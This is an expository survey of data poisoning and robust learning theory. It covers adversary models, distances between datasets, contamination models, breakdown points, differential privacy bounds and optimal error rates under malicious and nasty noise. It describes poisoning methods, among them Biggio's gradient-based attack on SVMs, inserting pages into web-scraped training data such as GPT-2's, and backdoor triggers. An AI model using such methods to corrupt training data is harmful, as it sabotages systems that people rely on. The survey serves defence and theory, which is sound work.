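# Robust learning under data poisoning: label flips, added and deleted training points, and distances between datasets

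## Corrupted training data and the adversary behind it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data. Someone who wants a spam filter to pass certain messages, or a bank's model to approve a certain loan, can tamper with the training data before the model is deployed. Robust learning is the study of methods whose predictions stay accurate, or at least change little, when some of the training data are wrong. Most of its theorems bound the damage as a function of the maximum difference between the corrupted and clean datasets. Such a theorem requires a precise definition of what learning achieves without interference and what the adversary can do.

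### Learning from clean examples

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces supervised learning through a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to predict which papayas are tasty. The newcomer records two features of each papaya, its colour and softness, then tastes it and labels it 1 if it is tasty and 0 if not. An example (x, y) consists of a papaya's features x and its label y, and the training set S contains n examples. A learner is an algorithm that takes a training set and returns a predictor h, a rule that assigns a label to every possible papaya.

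The standard model assumes an unknown probability distribution D over pairs (x, y). Every example in the training set S, and every example the learner meets later, is an independent draw from D. The test error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh draw. The learner cannot compute this because D is unknown, but it can compute the training error, the share of examples in S that h gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the hypothesis in a fixed class H that makes the fewest errors on S.

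ERM fails when H is too rich. For example, a predictor that stores the tasted papayas, repeats their recorded labels, and answers 0 for everything else has zero training error. But on an island where half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, its test error is one half. The usual remedy is to limit H in advance. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d measures how rich H is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way.

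Suppose the inputs are single numbers and H contains every rule that assigns 1 to numbers below some cut-off and 0 to the rest. Any one number can receive either label, depending on whether the cut-off lies above or below it. With two numbers, no cut-off gives 0 to the smaller and 1 to the larger. So d = 1, although H contains infinitely many rules. For rules that assign 1 inside an interval and 0 outside, d = 2, because no interval can produce the labels 1, 0, 1 on three numbers in increasing order.

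How well a learner can do also depends on whether H contains a perfect rule. In the realizable case, some hypothesis in H has zero test error. The agnostic case doesn't assume this. For example, two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, so no rule based on those features is always right. An agnostic learner aims only to come within a small margin ε of the best test error available in H. *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that, for binary labels, ERM succeeds in both cases exactly when d is finite. Ignoring a logarithmic factor and the allowance for an unlucky sample, the learner needs on the order of d/ε examples in the realizable case and d/ε² in the agnostic case. With ε at 1%, these are 100d and 10,000d.

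All of this assumes that S is a fair sample of D. If it isn't, a small d does not protect the learner. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) gives an example with two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1", and a population in which half of the inputs have each label. ERM then returns whichever label is in the majority in S. In a sample of 10,000, the number of 1s is within about 50 of 5,000 roughly two-thirds of the time, so an adversary can usually reverse the majority by flipping about 50 labels, or 0.5% of the data. Every prediction then changes, and the half of the population that always received correct predictions now always receives wrong ones. Average accuracy does not reveal this, because the test error is still one half.

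### What the adversary may change

We write S' for the corrupted dataset and m for its size, which may differ from n. The adversary's weakest power is the label flip, which changes an example's label but not its features. A company that pays outside workers to label images or loan files controls the files but not the labels, so a careless or bribed worker can mislabel as many examples as the company leaves unchecked. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) restricts its adversary to label flips because features can be hard to contaminate, while labels from external sources often contain errors already. Its example is a loan applicant who poisons the data so that the model approves their loan.

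Insertion, the addition of examples, needs no access to the existing records. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, observe that an attacker usually cannot reach a training database but may be able to supply new entries for it. They cite online malware collections and honeypots, which are decoy machines that gather samples of attacks. Scraping web pages for training data gives attackers the same opportunity on a larger scale. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 on pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that a handful of accounts would have been enough to add a page to that collection.

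Deletion is harder to notice. Suppose a clinic keeps its failed treatments out of a registry that a hospital uses to train a model. The model will overestimate the success rate, but checking individual records cannot reveal the problem because every record is true. The strongest adversary that Hu and colleagues consider can delete examples as well as insert them and flip labels.

A replacement exchanges one example for another, so the size of the dataset stays the same. A dishonest survey response has this effect, because a false record takes the place of a true one. If respondents lie only about the answer the model is meant to predict, the replacement is a label flip. Lies about age or income change the features and can move a record from one group of people into another. Dishonest answers also tend to cluster in certain subpopulations. Hu and colleagues cite surveys with this kind of response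 bias and argue that a worst case spread over the whole dataset describes it badly. A replacement has the same effect as a deletion followed by an insertion, so the measured amount of corruption depends on which operations one counts.

### Budget, knowledge and aim

The adversary's budget is the most corruption allowed, either as a number of examples or as a fraction η of the training set. With n = 1,000 and η = 0.01, the adversary may corrupt ten examples. In some models the adversary chooses which ten, while in others the examples open to corruption are selected at random and there are only about ten of them. Whether a budget is realistic depends on how the data was collected. Jagielski and colleagues object that many attacks on overall accuracy require control of a large share of the training set, such as 10 or 20 per cent, which few outsiders could obtain in a large and diverse collection.

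Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more widely. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) treat the learning algorithm as public, as is standard in computer security, and doubt that keeping the training set secret helps much. Biggio and colleagues also let the attacker see the training data. They call this assumption generally unrealistic but defend it because an attacker could use a substitute sample from the same distribution, and because the analysis then covers the worst case. Gupta and colleagues assume a less informed attacker, who knows the hypothesis class but not the training procedure or the loss function it minimises.

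An attack is more alarming the less the attacker needs to know, but a guarantee for a defence is worth more when it holds against an adversary who knows everything, because it then also holds against any adversary who knows less.

In the theory, it matters particularly whether the adversary knows the test example and whether it knows the learner's random bits. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study an adversary who sees both the training set S and the input on which the learner will be tested before deciding what to corrupt. Their example is a business that plants fake likes, shares and comments in a social network's data to push its content to particular users. The standard theorems no longer apply because the corrupted training set can depend on the test example, whereas the two are independent in the clean model. Some learners also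 choose among hypotheses partly at random, and an adversary who sees the random bits before poisoning the data might be able to exploit them.

An adversary may want to lower overall accuracy, cause one wrong prediction, or harm one group without others noticing. Each aim needs its own measure of damage: test error, the probability of a mistake on the chosen input, and the error or mean prediction within the group. The example with two constant hypotheses shows how much these measures can differ.

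Training data is often corrupted without anyone intending harm. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, mention an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable communication equipment, which can mangle data in bursts and in no predictable pattern. They see no good reason to assume that such errors have a convenient form, so they assume the worst case. Treating the errors as an adversary's choices yields guarantees that hold whatever the cause, but the tolerable noise rates are far lower than for well-behaved noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial models with "benign" ones such as random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2. Many efficient learning algorithms have versions that can handle this kind of random noise.

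The adversaries in these works combine the four choices in different ways:

| Work | May change | How much | Knows | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | Whole examples | Each example with probability η | True rule, distributions, learner's current state | High error overall |
| Biggio and colleagues | Inserts examples | One, then several | Training data and algorithm | High error overall |
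| Jagielski and colleagues | Inserts examples | A small number | Loss function, model design and a similar dataset | Errors in one subpopulation only |
| Gupta and colleagues | Flips labels | As few as will do | Clean dataset and hypothesis class | A chosen label for one input |
| Chornomaz and colleagues | Replaces examples | Up to a fraction η | S, the test example and, in one version, the random bits | One wrong prediction |
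| Hu and colleagues | Flips, inserts and deletes | Any amount, counted group by group | No limit | A shift in a group's mean prediction |

### Early history

Theoretical work on corrupted training data begins with Valiant (1985), *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, which added errors to the model of learning from independent draws that Leslie Valiant had published a year earlier. As Kearns and Li describe his model, each request for an example fails independently with a fixed probability, and when it fails, an adversary with unlimited computing power may supply anything. Valiant analysed how much error an algorithm could tolerate when learning conjunctions, which are rules that require several yes-or-no features to hold at once. He suggested that learning might be feasible "only … with very low error rates". Kearns and Li later proved limits that support this, and also gave efficient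 algorithms that compensate for arbitrary errors when the rate is small enough.

Computer-security researchers started from working systems. The running example of Barreno and colleagues is an intrusion detection system, a program that learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins. They sort attacks along three axes. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished system. Attacks also range from targeted, aimed at one point or a few, to indiscriminate, aimed at a broad class. Finally, an integrity attack lets intrusions through, while an availability attack causes so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the system becomes unusable, and administrators may switch it off. They also warn that an attacker can gradually shift the behaviour of a system that keeps learning while in use. None of the three axes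 measures how much data the attacker controls, which is the quantity the theorems depend on.

Poisoning is a causative attack, while the better-known evasion attack is exploratory. In an evasion attack, the model has learned from sound data, and the attacker disguises an input at test time, for instance by rewording a spam message until the filter passes it. In the poisoning attacks that *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) covers, the attacker injects samples into the training set and leaves the test data alone. The two need different defenses, because a model that resists small changes to its inputs may still have learned the wrong rule. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters both stages, planting a pattern in the training data and later adding the same pattern to a test input to trigger the mistake.

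Biggio and colleagues showed in 2012 how much a single well-chosen training example could damage a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Their attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the label of the other, and then adjusts its features in small steps. At each step, the attacker retrains the classifier with the false example included, estimates on separate data which small change would raise the loss fastest, and makes that change. They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images per run. In the runs they display, one inserted image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. In one case, the inserted image began as a 7 labelled "1", and its lower part straightened until it resembled a 1.

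Each attack started from a plain mislabelled image, which did much less damage than the final version, so most of the harm came from the choice of features. Inserting more images raised the average error steadily, though results varied widely between runs, which the authors attribute to the small samples. One image in a training set of about a hundred is a budget of roughly one per cent, far larger than one image among millions.

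## Measuring the distance between two datasets

An adversary's budget is a limit on the distance d(S, S') between the clean dataset S and the corrupted dataset S'. With a budget of k, the adversary can produce any S' in the ball of radius k around S, meaning any S' with d(S, S') ≤ k. A robustness theorem covers the whole ball, so the defender does not have to guess which attack the adversary will choose. Researchers use several distances, and the same tampering can count as 0, 1 or 2 depending on which one they use.

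### Flips, replacements, insertions and deletions

The Hamming distance between two datasets of equal size is the number of positions at which they differ. The ball of radius k around a dataset contains every dataset an adversary can produce by replacing up to k examples, so this distance fits the adversary of Chornomaz and colleagues. Label Hamming distance is the same count for two datasets whose features agree at every position, so only the labels can differ. It fits an adversary who can only flip labels, such as the loan applicant in Gupta and colleagues' example.

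Neither count makes sense when S and S' have different sizes. For insertions and deletions we need the symmetric difference of two multisets, which are collections that may contain the same item more than once. Hu and colleagues write μ(x) for the number of times x appears in S, and μ'(x) for the number of times it appears in S'. Summing the differences gives the distance

d_sym(S, S') = Σ_x |μ(x) − μ'(x)|.

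This distance is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one dataset into the other. Turning μ into μ' means inserting the missing copies of x where μ'(x) is larger than μ(x), and deleting the surplus where it is smaller. The ball of radius k therefore describes an adversary who makes at most k insertions and deletions in total. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) and *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) use this distance between ordinary sets. A set records only whether an example is present, so inserting a second copy of an existing example leaves the set distance at zero.

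The x in the formula can stand for a labelled example or for its features alone. Hu and colleagues use the features alone and count label changes in a separate term. Their group-restricted distance dist_C(S, S') applies both terms to the members of one group.

Suppose the newcomer to the papaya island scores softness from 1 to 10 and has tasted four papayas, in this order: (2, 0), (5, 1), (5, 0), (8, 1). The two papayas of softness 5 tasted different.

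| Change to the dataset | Label Hamming | Hamming | Symmetric difference, labelled examples | Symmetric difference, features alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip (2, 0) to (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Replace (8, 1) with (6, 1) | undefined | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Insert a second (5, 1) | undefined | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Delete (8, 1) | undefined | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange the labels of the two 5s | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

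The flip in the first row lowers μ(2, 0) from 1 to 0 and raises μ(2, 1) from 0 to 1, so the sum is 2. The softness scores do not change, so the distance between the features is 0, and it would stay 0 even if the adversary flipped all four labels. Levine and Feizi point out that any distortion of an example adds two to the symmetric difference. A guarantee up to a symmetric difference of 10 therefore covers ten insertions but only five flips. Levine and Feizi treat label flipping as a separate threat model, in which they count the changed labels.

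The last row differs from the others because the adversary has changed two labels but left the multiset the same. Hamming distance, unlike the symmetric difference, depends on the order of the examples, which can make it much larger. For example, if someone puts a new papaya (1, 0) at the front of the list and drops the last one, every position changes and the Hamming distance is 4, but the symmetric difference is only 2.

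OpenDP, an open-source library for the private analysis of sensitive data, includes a "change-one" distance, which ignores the order of the examples, alongside Hamming distance. For datasets of equal size, it is half the symmetric difference and equals the smallest Hamming distance over all reorderings. This is because matching the examples that the two datasets share leaves the same number unmatched on each side, and each pair of unmatched examples is one replacement.

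Whether order should count depends on the learner. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples in sequence, and a different sequence can produce a different model. Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training, so the result depends only on which examples are present. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the order is the same for the clean and corrupted data, and they warn that their guarantees hold only under this and their other assumptions about training.

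### Adversaries who can only add or only delete

All of these distances are symmetric, so d(S, S') = d(S', S). Inserting a point into S to get S' is the reverse of deleting it from S' to get S, and the symmetric difference counts insertions and deletions equally. Many real adversaries can only insert points or only delete them, so they can reach only part of the ball. The clinic that withholds its failed treatments can only delete records from the registry, while someone who posts web pages for a crawler to collect can only add data.

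If softness is a whole number from 1 to 10, there are 20 possible labelled papayas, and the ball of radius 2 in symmetric difference around the four-papaya dataset S contains 317 datasets. An adversary who can only insert points can reach 231 of them, and one who can only delete points can reach 11, counting S itself in both cases. The other 76 require one deletion and one insertion, and four of those result from flipping one label.

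A guarantee for the whole ball also holds against a one-sided adversary, but it may be weaker than necessary. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, separate six adversaries who may make at most ρ changes:

| Permitted operations | Size m of the corrupted dataset |
|---|---|
| Insert | n to n + ρ |
| Delete | n − ρ to n |
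| Modify | n |
| Insert or modify | n to n + ρ |
| Delete or modify | n − ρ to n |
| Insert, delete or modify | n − ρ to n + ρ |

The defence of Chen and colleagues trains many classifiers on random subsamples of the data and lets them vote. A prediction is safe against ρ changes if the leading label beats the runner-up by a large enough margin, which depends on what the adversary can do. For 50,000 training examples, subsamples of 1,000 drawn with replacement, and ρ = 10, their theorem requires a margin of about 36 percentage points against an adversary who can modify examples, and about 22 against one who can only insert them. Modification requires a larger margin because it replaces a clean example with a false one, whereas insertion leaves every clean example in the pool.

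Chen and colleagues leave out a seventh adversary, who may insert and delete examples but not modify them. They argue that deleting k examples and inserting k new ones is equivalent to modifying k examples. This is true when the two numbers match, but the adversary can also delete one papaya from a dataset of four and insert two, which leaves five. Modification can't produce that dataset because it never changes the size.

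The number of operations can differ too. If ρ limits the total, a modification counts as one operation, while the matching deletion and insertion count as two. With ρ = 1, an adversary who modifies points can reach the 76 mixed datasets in the papaya example, but one who inserts or deletes points can't reach any of them.

The omission is harmless if the budget allows ρ insertions and, separately, ρ deletions. A deletion and an insertion together make a modification, and any unpaired change is a plain insertion or deletion. This adversary can therefore reach exactly the same datasets as one who makes up to ρ changes of any kind, so the seventh case duplicates the most permissive entry in the list, not the entry for modification alone.

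### How far the examples move

Hamming distance counts a change in a papaya's recorded softness from 8 to 7 the same as a change from 8 to 1. That is too coarse for a clean-label attack, in which the attacker keeps an image's correct label and alters its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) measures the change to each image with an ℓp norm and adds up the results. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value.

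Hamming distance counts the points that changed, while a summed distance adds up how far each point moved, so the two can rank attacks in opposite orders. Moving each of 10,000 images by 0.001 gives a Hamming distance of 10,000 and a summed distance of 10. Replacing a single image with another at distance 20 gives a Hamming distance of 1 and a summed distance of 20. A theorem that guarantees robustness up to a small summed distance may therefore offer no protection against a single arbitrary replacement.

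Computing the summed distance also requires a clean counterpart for every altered image. The attacker that Hong and colleagues describe adds perturbed images to the training set, and that set has no originals to compare them with. Their distance fits this attacker only if the unaltered versions of the added images count as part of the clean dataset.

How one combines the changes also makes a large difference. Levine and Feizi object that a defence by Weber and colleagues, which takes a single ℓ2 norm over all the pixels in the training set, can certify only very small distortions. The defence's largest reported certificate on a set of 13,007 handwritten digits was 2 pixels. If an attacker moves each of those images by 0.01 in ℓ2 norm, the distances for the individual images add up to about 130, while the single norm over the whole set is about 1.1, because it adds the squares of the changes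 before taking the root.

Sosnin and colleagues define a bounded model in which the adversary can choose any subset of examples up to a fixed size and change the features and label of each, with separate limits on the two changes. They also define a removal model and a replacement model, and write that replacement generalises the other two. Replacement does include every bounded change, but it excludes pure removal, because their formula requires as many new examples as removed ones and so the dataset cannot shrink.

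### Distances between distributions

Statisticians often describe corruption as a change to the distribution that generates the data. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is ½ Σ_z |P(z) − Q(z)|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event.

A dataset also defines an empirical distribution, which gives each of its n examples a weight of 1/n. For two datasets of equal size, the total variation distance between their empirical distributions is d_sym(S, S')/(2n), so flipping one of the four papaya labels moves the distribution by ¼. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) relies on the same correspondence, stating that letting an adversary replace up to εn examples is equivalent to allowing a total variation distance of up to ε between the two empirical distributions.

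The correspondence fails when the sizes differ. Inserting a second copy of each papaya gives a symmetric difference of 4 but a total variation distance of 0. The duplication does not affect a learner that depends only on proportions, such as ERM, but it can affect one whose settings depend on the number of examples.

In 1964, Peter Huber proposed a narrower model, in which the data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εH, where P is the clean distribution and H is any distribution the adversary chooses. Every such mixture lies within total variation distance ε of P, but *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that contamination in total variation is strictly stronger. Under Huber's model, every event keeps at least 1 − ε times its original probability, whereas an adversary limited only by total variation can remove as much probability as an event has,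 up to ε.

The difference matters for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and ε is 10%. An adversary limited by total variation can remove the group from the data entirely. Under Huber's model, genuine members still make up at least 4.5% of the data, but the adversary can place all of H inside the group, so that about 69% of the examples that seem to come from it are false.

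In subtractive contamination, the counterpart of Huber's additive model, the adversary removes some of the probability and rescales the rest. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) compares subtractive, additive and total variation contamination on the task of deciding which of two distributions produced the data. For additive and total variation contamination, statisticians have known for over 60 years which pair of contaminated distributions is hardest to tell apart. The paper provides the corresponding result for subtractive contamination and describes its earlier absence as surprising.

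These models also differ in whether the adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. An adversary who alters the distribution acts before the sample is drawn, so the number of corrupted examples varies by chance. In the strong contamination model, which *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) adopts, the adversary inspects the sample and then replaces any ηn of its points. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* likens this model to nasty noise, the corresponding model for labelled examples.

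How much an adversary gains from seeing the sample depends on the task. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) reports sharp separations between an adaptive adversary, who sees the sample, and an oblivious one, who does not. In the binary testing problem of the 2026 paper, the two adversaries are almost equally powerful. The number of examples needed against an adaptive adversary at level ε lies between the numbers needed against an oblivious one at levels slightly below and slightly above ε.

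### The breakdown point

In robust statistics, an estimator is often summarised by its breakdown point, which measures how much contamination can make its answer arbitrarily bad. Donoho and Huber introduced the finite-sample version in 1983. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) compares its two common forms. For a dataset of n points, the addition breakdown point is k/(n + k), where k is the smallest number of added points that can drive the estimate to infinity. The replacement breakdown point is k/n, where k is the smallest number of replaced points that can do the same.

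An adversary can move the mean arbitrarily far by adding or replacing a single observation, so the mean's breakdown points are 1/(n + 1) for addition and 1/n for replacement. The median is much harder to move. With five observations, the adversary must add five more or replace three, so the breakdown points are 5/10 and 3/5. With 1,001 observations, they are 50% and about 50.05%.

Serfling proves that if an estimator's addition and replacement breakdown points approach limits as n grows, the limits are equal. This is because replacing k of n points leaves n − k genuine points and k false ones, as does adding k false points to a dataset of n − k, so the false share is k/n in both cases. When these limits exist, one estimator's limiting addition breakdown point can therefore be compared with another's limiting replacement breakdown point. Some authors prefer addition because they do not have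 to decide which points to replace, while others prefer replacement because it stays with the dataset at hand.

A breakdown point can lie well inside the range from zero to one half. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which takes the median of the averages of all pairs of observations, has a limiting breakdown point of about 29%. A pair is clean only if both its observations are, so when a share r of the data is false, about (1 − r)² of the pairs are clean. The fraction of clean pairs falls to one half at r ≈ 0.29.

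A high breakdown point is weak protection for a classifier, because it rules out only unlimited damage. For example, the majority label is the median of a list of 0s and 1s, and the median has a breakdown point of about one half, but flipping about 50 labels was usually enough to reverse the majority in a balanced sample of 10,000.

### Differential privacy and several changes at once

Differential privacy limits how far the output of a randomised algorithm can depend on any one record. Its original purpose is to protect the people in a dataset, but the same limit applies when the changed record is a poisoned one. In the definition that Sosnin and colleagues use, an algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S' and every set O of possible outputs,

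Pr[A(S') ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S) ∈ O] + δ.

Here ε measures how much the probabilities may change and is not a share of the data. For small ε, the factor e^ε is close to 1 + ε. The term δ allows an additional change, usually tiny.

The meaning of a differential privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. OpenDP's *a framework to understand dp* gives the add-or-remove version, in which neighbours have a symmetric difference of at most one. This version is called "unbounded" differential privacy because dataset size can vary. In the replace version, neighbours have the same size and differ in one record. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* also calls the replace version "bounded" differential privacy. Sosnin and colleagues use this version, with neighbours at a Hamming distance of 1.

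With δ = 0, a learner that satisfies the add-or-remove version with parameter ε satisfies the replace version with 2ε, because a replacement is one removal and one addition. The converse is false. An algorithm that publishes the number of records satisfies the replace version with ε = 0 but violates the add-or-remove version, because adding one record always changes its output.

An adversary usually changes more than one record. If k changes lead from S to S', one can apply the definition to each step in turn, and the factors multiply. This gives the group privacy bound:

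Pr[A(S') ∈ O] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[A(S) ∈ O] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

"Group" here means any k records, wherever they are, and not a subpopulation.

For example, take the add-or-remove version with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and suppose that a learner trained on clean data gives a wrong prediction for an input with probability 10%. After ten insertions or deletions, that probability is at most e × 10%, or about 27%. Ten replacements count as twenty changes, so the bound rises to e² × 10%, or about 74%. With 24 or more insertions or deletions, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Setting δ to one in a million instead of 0 adds only about 0.0016 percentage points to the bound after ten changes.

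The bound holds for every S and S', so it does not require the clean data to be a fair sample of D. But its probabilities are over the learner's random choices, with the dataset already fixed, so it does not protect against an adversary who sees those choices before tampering with the data.

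## Adversarial noise models and the smallest average error

When part of the training data is corrupted, a learner generally cannot reach zero test error, even with unlimited data and computing time. The smallest error it can guarantee depends on what the adversary may change, who selects the corrupted examples, and whether the learner must give each input a fixed label or may randomize its answers. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) settled the remaining cases for the four standard noise models.

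All four models assume the realizable case, in which one hypothesis in H, the target, labels every input correctly. Only the adversary introduces mistakes.

### Four noise models

In Valiant's 1985 malicious noise model, each example in turn is a clean draw from D with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the adversary supplies any example it likes. The adversary therefore cannot choose which examples to corrupt, and Kearns and Li assume that it does not know the examples still to come. They also mention a stronger adversary that may alter a fixed share of the whole sample.

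Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, turned that idea into a model of its own. (PAC, for "probably approximately correct", is the usual name for the theory of learning from independent draws.) Nasty noise has three steps:

1. Chance draws a clean sample of n examples from D, all with correct labels.
2. The adversary inspects the whole sample and chooses which examples to corrupt.
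3. It replaces each of them with any example it likes.

The number of examples the nasty adversary replaces must follow a binomial distribution with n trials and probability η. With n = 1,000 and η = 0.1, it is between 90 and 110 about two-thirds of the time. The number of corrupted examples has the same distribution under malicious noise. The nasty adversary is more powerful because, as *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) explains, it can inspect all the clean examples before deciding which to replace. It can therefore remove every example of a rare kind, while a malicious adversary can change only the examples selected by chance.

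Nasty classification noise follows the same steps, except that the adversary may change only labels. In agnostic noise, the adversary also changes only labels, but it must choose a labelling rule f before the sample is drawn. The rule may be random, and it must disagree with the target on at most a fraction η of draws from D. The learner then receives independent examples labelled by f.

| Model | Who selects the corrupted examples | What may change | What the adversary sees first |
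|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Chance | Features and label | The examples so far |
| Nasty | The adversary | Features and label | The whole clean sample |
| Nasty classification | The adversary | Label | The whole clean sample |
| Agnostic | The adversary's rule f, fixed in advance | Label | Nothing |

The usual agnostic learner, which aims to come close to the best test error in H, gets the same kind of data, but its error counts disagreements with the labels that f produces. Blanc points out that ERM already achieves the best possible error on that measure, about η. The results below count disagreements with the target, which matter more to someone who wants correct predictions despite the tampering.

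### Two targets that produce the same data

Bshouty and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η under nasty noise for any nontrivial hypothesis class. The proof applies to deterministic hypotheses, which always give the same input the same label.

Suppose two targets agree on every input except x\*, which D produces with probability 2η. The first target labels x\* 0 and the second labels it 1. The adversary flips the label of each copy of x\* in the sample independently with probability 1/2. Each example is therefore corrupt with probability 2η · 1/2 = η, so the number of corruptions has exactly the distribution that the model requires.

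After this attack, the labels on x\* are fair coin tosses whichever target is true, and all the other examples look the same under both. The two targets therefore produce identically distributed datasets, so more data does not help. A deterministic hypothesis has to label x\* either 0 or 1, and it has error 2η if the true target gives x\* the other label.

With η = 0.1, this could be an island where one papaya in five has the same colour and softness. A sample of 1,000 contains about 200 of these papayas, and the adversary mislabels about 100 of them. The attack causes errors only on this kind of papaya. If x\* described a group of people instead, a predictor with 80% accuracy overall could be wrong about every member of the group.

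The adversary in this proof changes only labels, and it could have committed to the coin tosses before seeing any data. The bound of 2η therefore also holds for nasty classification noise and agnostic noise.

ERM matches the bound. The target disagrees with at most a share η of the corrupted dataset S', so the hypothesis that ERM chooses does too. Since S and S' also differ on at most a share η, this hypothesis disagrees with at most 2η of the clean dataset S. With enough examples, its test error is close to that figure. (The realised share of corruptions can slightly exceed η by chance, but the excess vanishes as n grows.)

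Malicious noise allows a smaller error because the adversary cannot remove the clean copies of x\* and has to match them with mislabeled copies. If D produces x\* with probability p, the clean copies make up (1 − η)p of the data, and the adversary can add at most η. These amounts are equal when p = η/(1 − η), or 11.1% for η = 0.1. This is the optimal error for deterministic hypotheses, and ERM again achieves it. ERM's hypothesis makes at most ηn mistakes on the whole sample, so even if all of them fall on the (1 − η)n clean examples, its error there is at most η/(1 − η).

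### Answering at random

A randomised hypothesis outputs a probability for each label. In the example with nasty noise, it can give x\* the label 1 with probability 1/2, which gives an error of η under either target. Any other probability would lower the error under one target and raise it under the other. Blanc argues that the classical bound is unsatisfactory because the adversary labels x\* at random while the learner must commit to one answer. When the label is uncertain, a probability is more useful than a yes or no, as in a weather forecast.

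This example shows only that the old proof does not rule out a better error. A learner also has to do well against every other attack, on every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension. Blanc constructs such learners and proves that their errors are the smallest possible:

| Noise | Deterministic optimum | At η = 0.1 | Randomised optimum | At η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 5.6% |
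| Nasty, D unknown | 2η | 20% | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty, D known | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |
| Label-only (nasty classification or agnostic) | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

For malicious noise, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 1999 that no learner could get its error below half of η/(1 − η). They could reach that value only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to d, they reached 6/7 of η/(1 − η), or 9.5% for η = 0.1, and their method did not appear to be efficient. For nasty noise, the best known lower and upper bounds had been η and 2η, and the smallest achievable error for unknown D turned out to be 3η/2.

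Blanc's learners come within ε of the values in the table. They need about d/ε² examples for malicious and nasty noise and d/ε⁴ for label-only noise. With ε at 1%, these are 10,000d and 100 million d. The label-only figure falls to roughly 100d if an error of 1.01η + ε is acceptable. All these counts omit constants and logarithmic factors.

None of these optimal errors grows with d. But when the adversary also knows the test input, Chornomaz and colleagues find that the optimal excess error is larger, of order √(dη).

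The advantage of randomised hypotheses depends on how often D produces the same input. The lower bound of 2η requires a single input with probability 2η, and Blanc notes that a learner could usually memorise the labels of inputs this frequent. If no input has probability above p_max, tossing the coins for all inputs once, in advance, gives a deterministic hypothesis whose error is larger by at most the order of √p_max, up to a factor that depends on the allowed failure probability. A deterministic predictor can therefore also achieve error below 2η on a collection of photographs where hardly any two are identical.

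### Why an unknown distribution costs η/2

Under nasty noise, the optimal error rises from η to 3η/2 when the learner does not know the distribution D. Blanc proves this with an attack that corrupts two inputs in different ways.

Suppose H can label 1,003 inputs in every possible way, and η is 0.1. In the clean population, two of the inputs, a and b, each have a probability of about 10%, and the other 1,001 share the rest equally, with 0.08% each. The adversary deletes the examples of b and fills nearly all of the freed places with copies of a that have the wrong label, so that a makes up about 20% of the data and its two labels are equally likely. It fills the remaining places with wrongly labeled copies of b, so that b makes up 0.08% of the data.

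The learner's data contain one input, a, with random labels and 1,002 others that are equally frequent and consistently labelled. The learner cannot do better than guess on a, which adds 5 percentage points to the error. On the others, its best option is to follow the labels, because they are correct for every input except b. Since b makes up 10% of the real population, the total error is 15%. A learner that knew D would detect that b was almost missing from the data and would not rely on the few labels left on it.

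This proof gives a bound of 3η/2 minus a term of order 1/d, so it requires a rich hypothesis class. For a class with a small VC dimension, such as cut-offs on a single feature, it leaves open whether a learner could do better than 3η/2.

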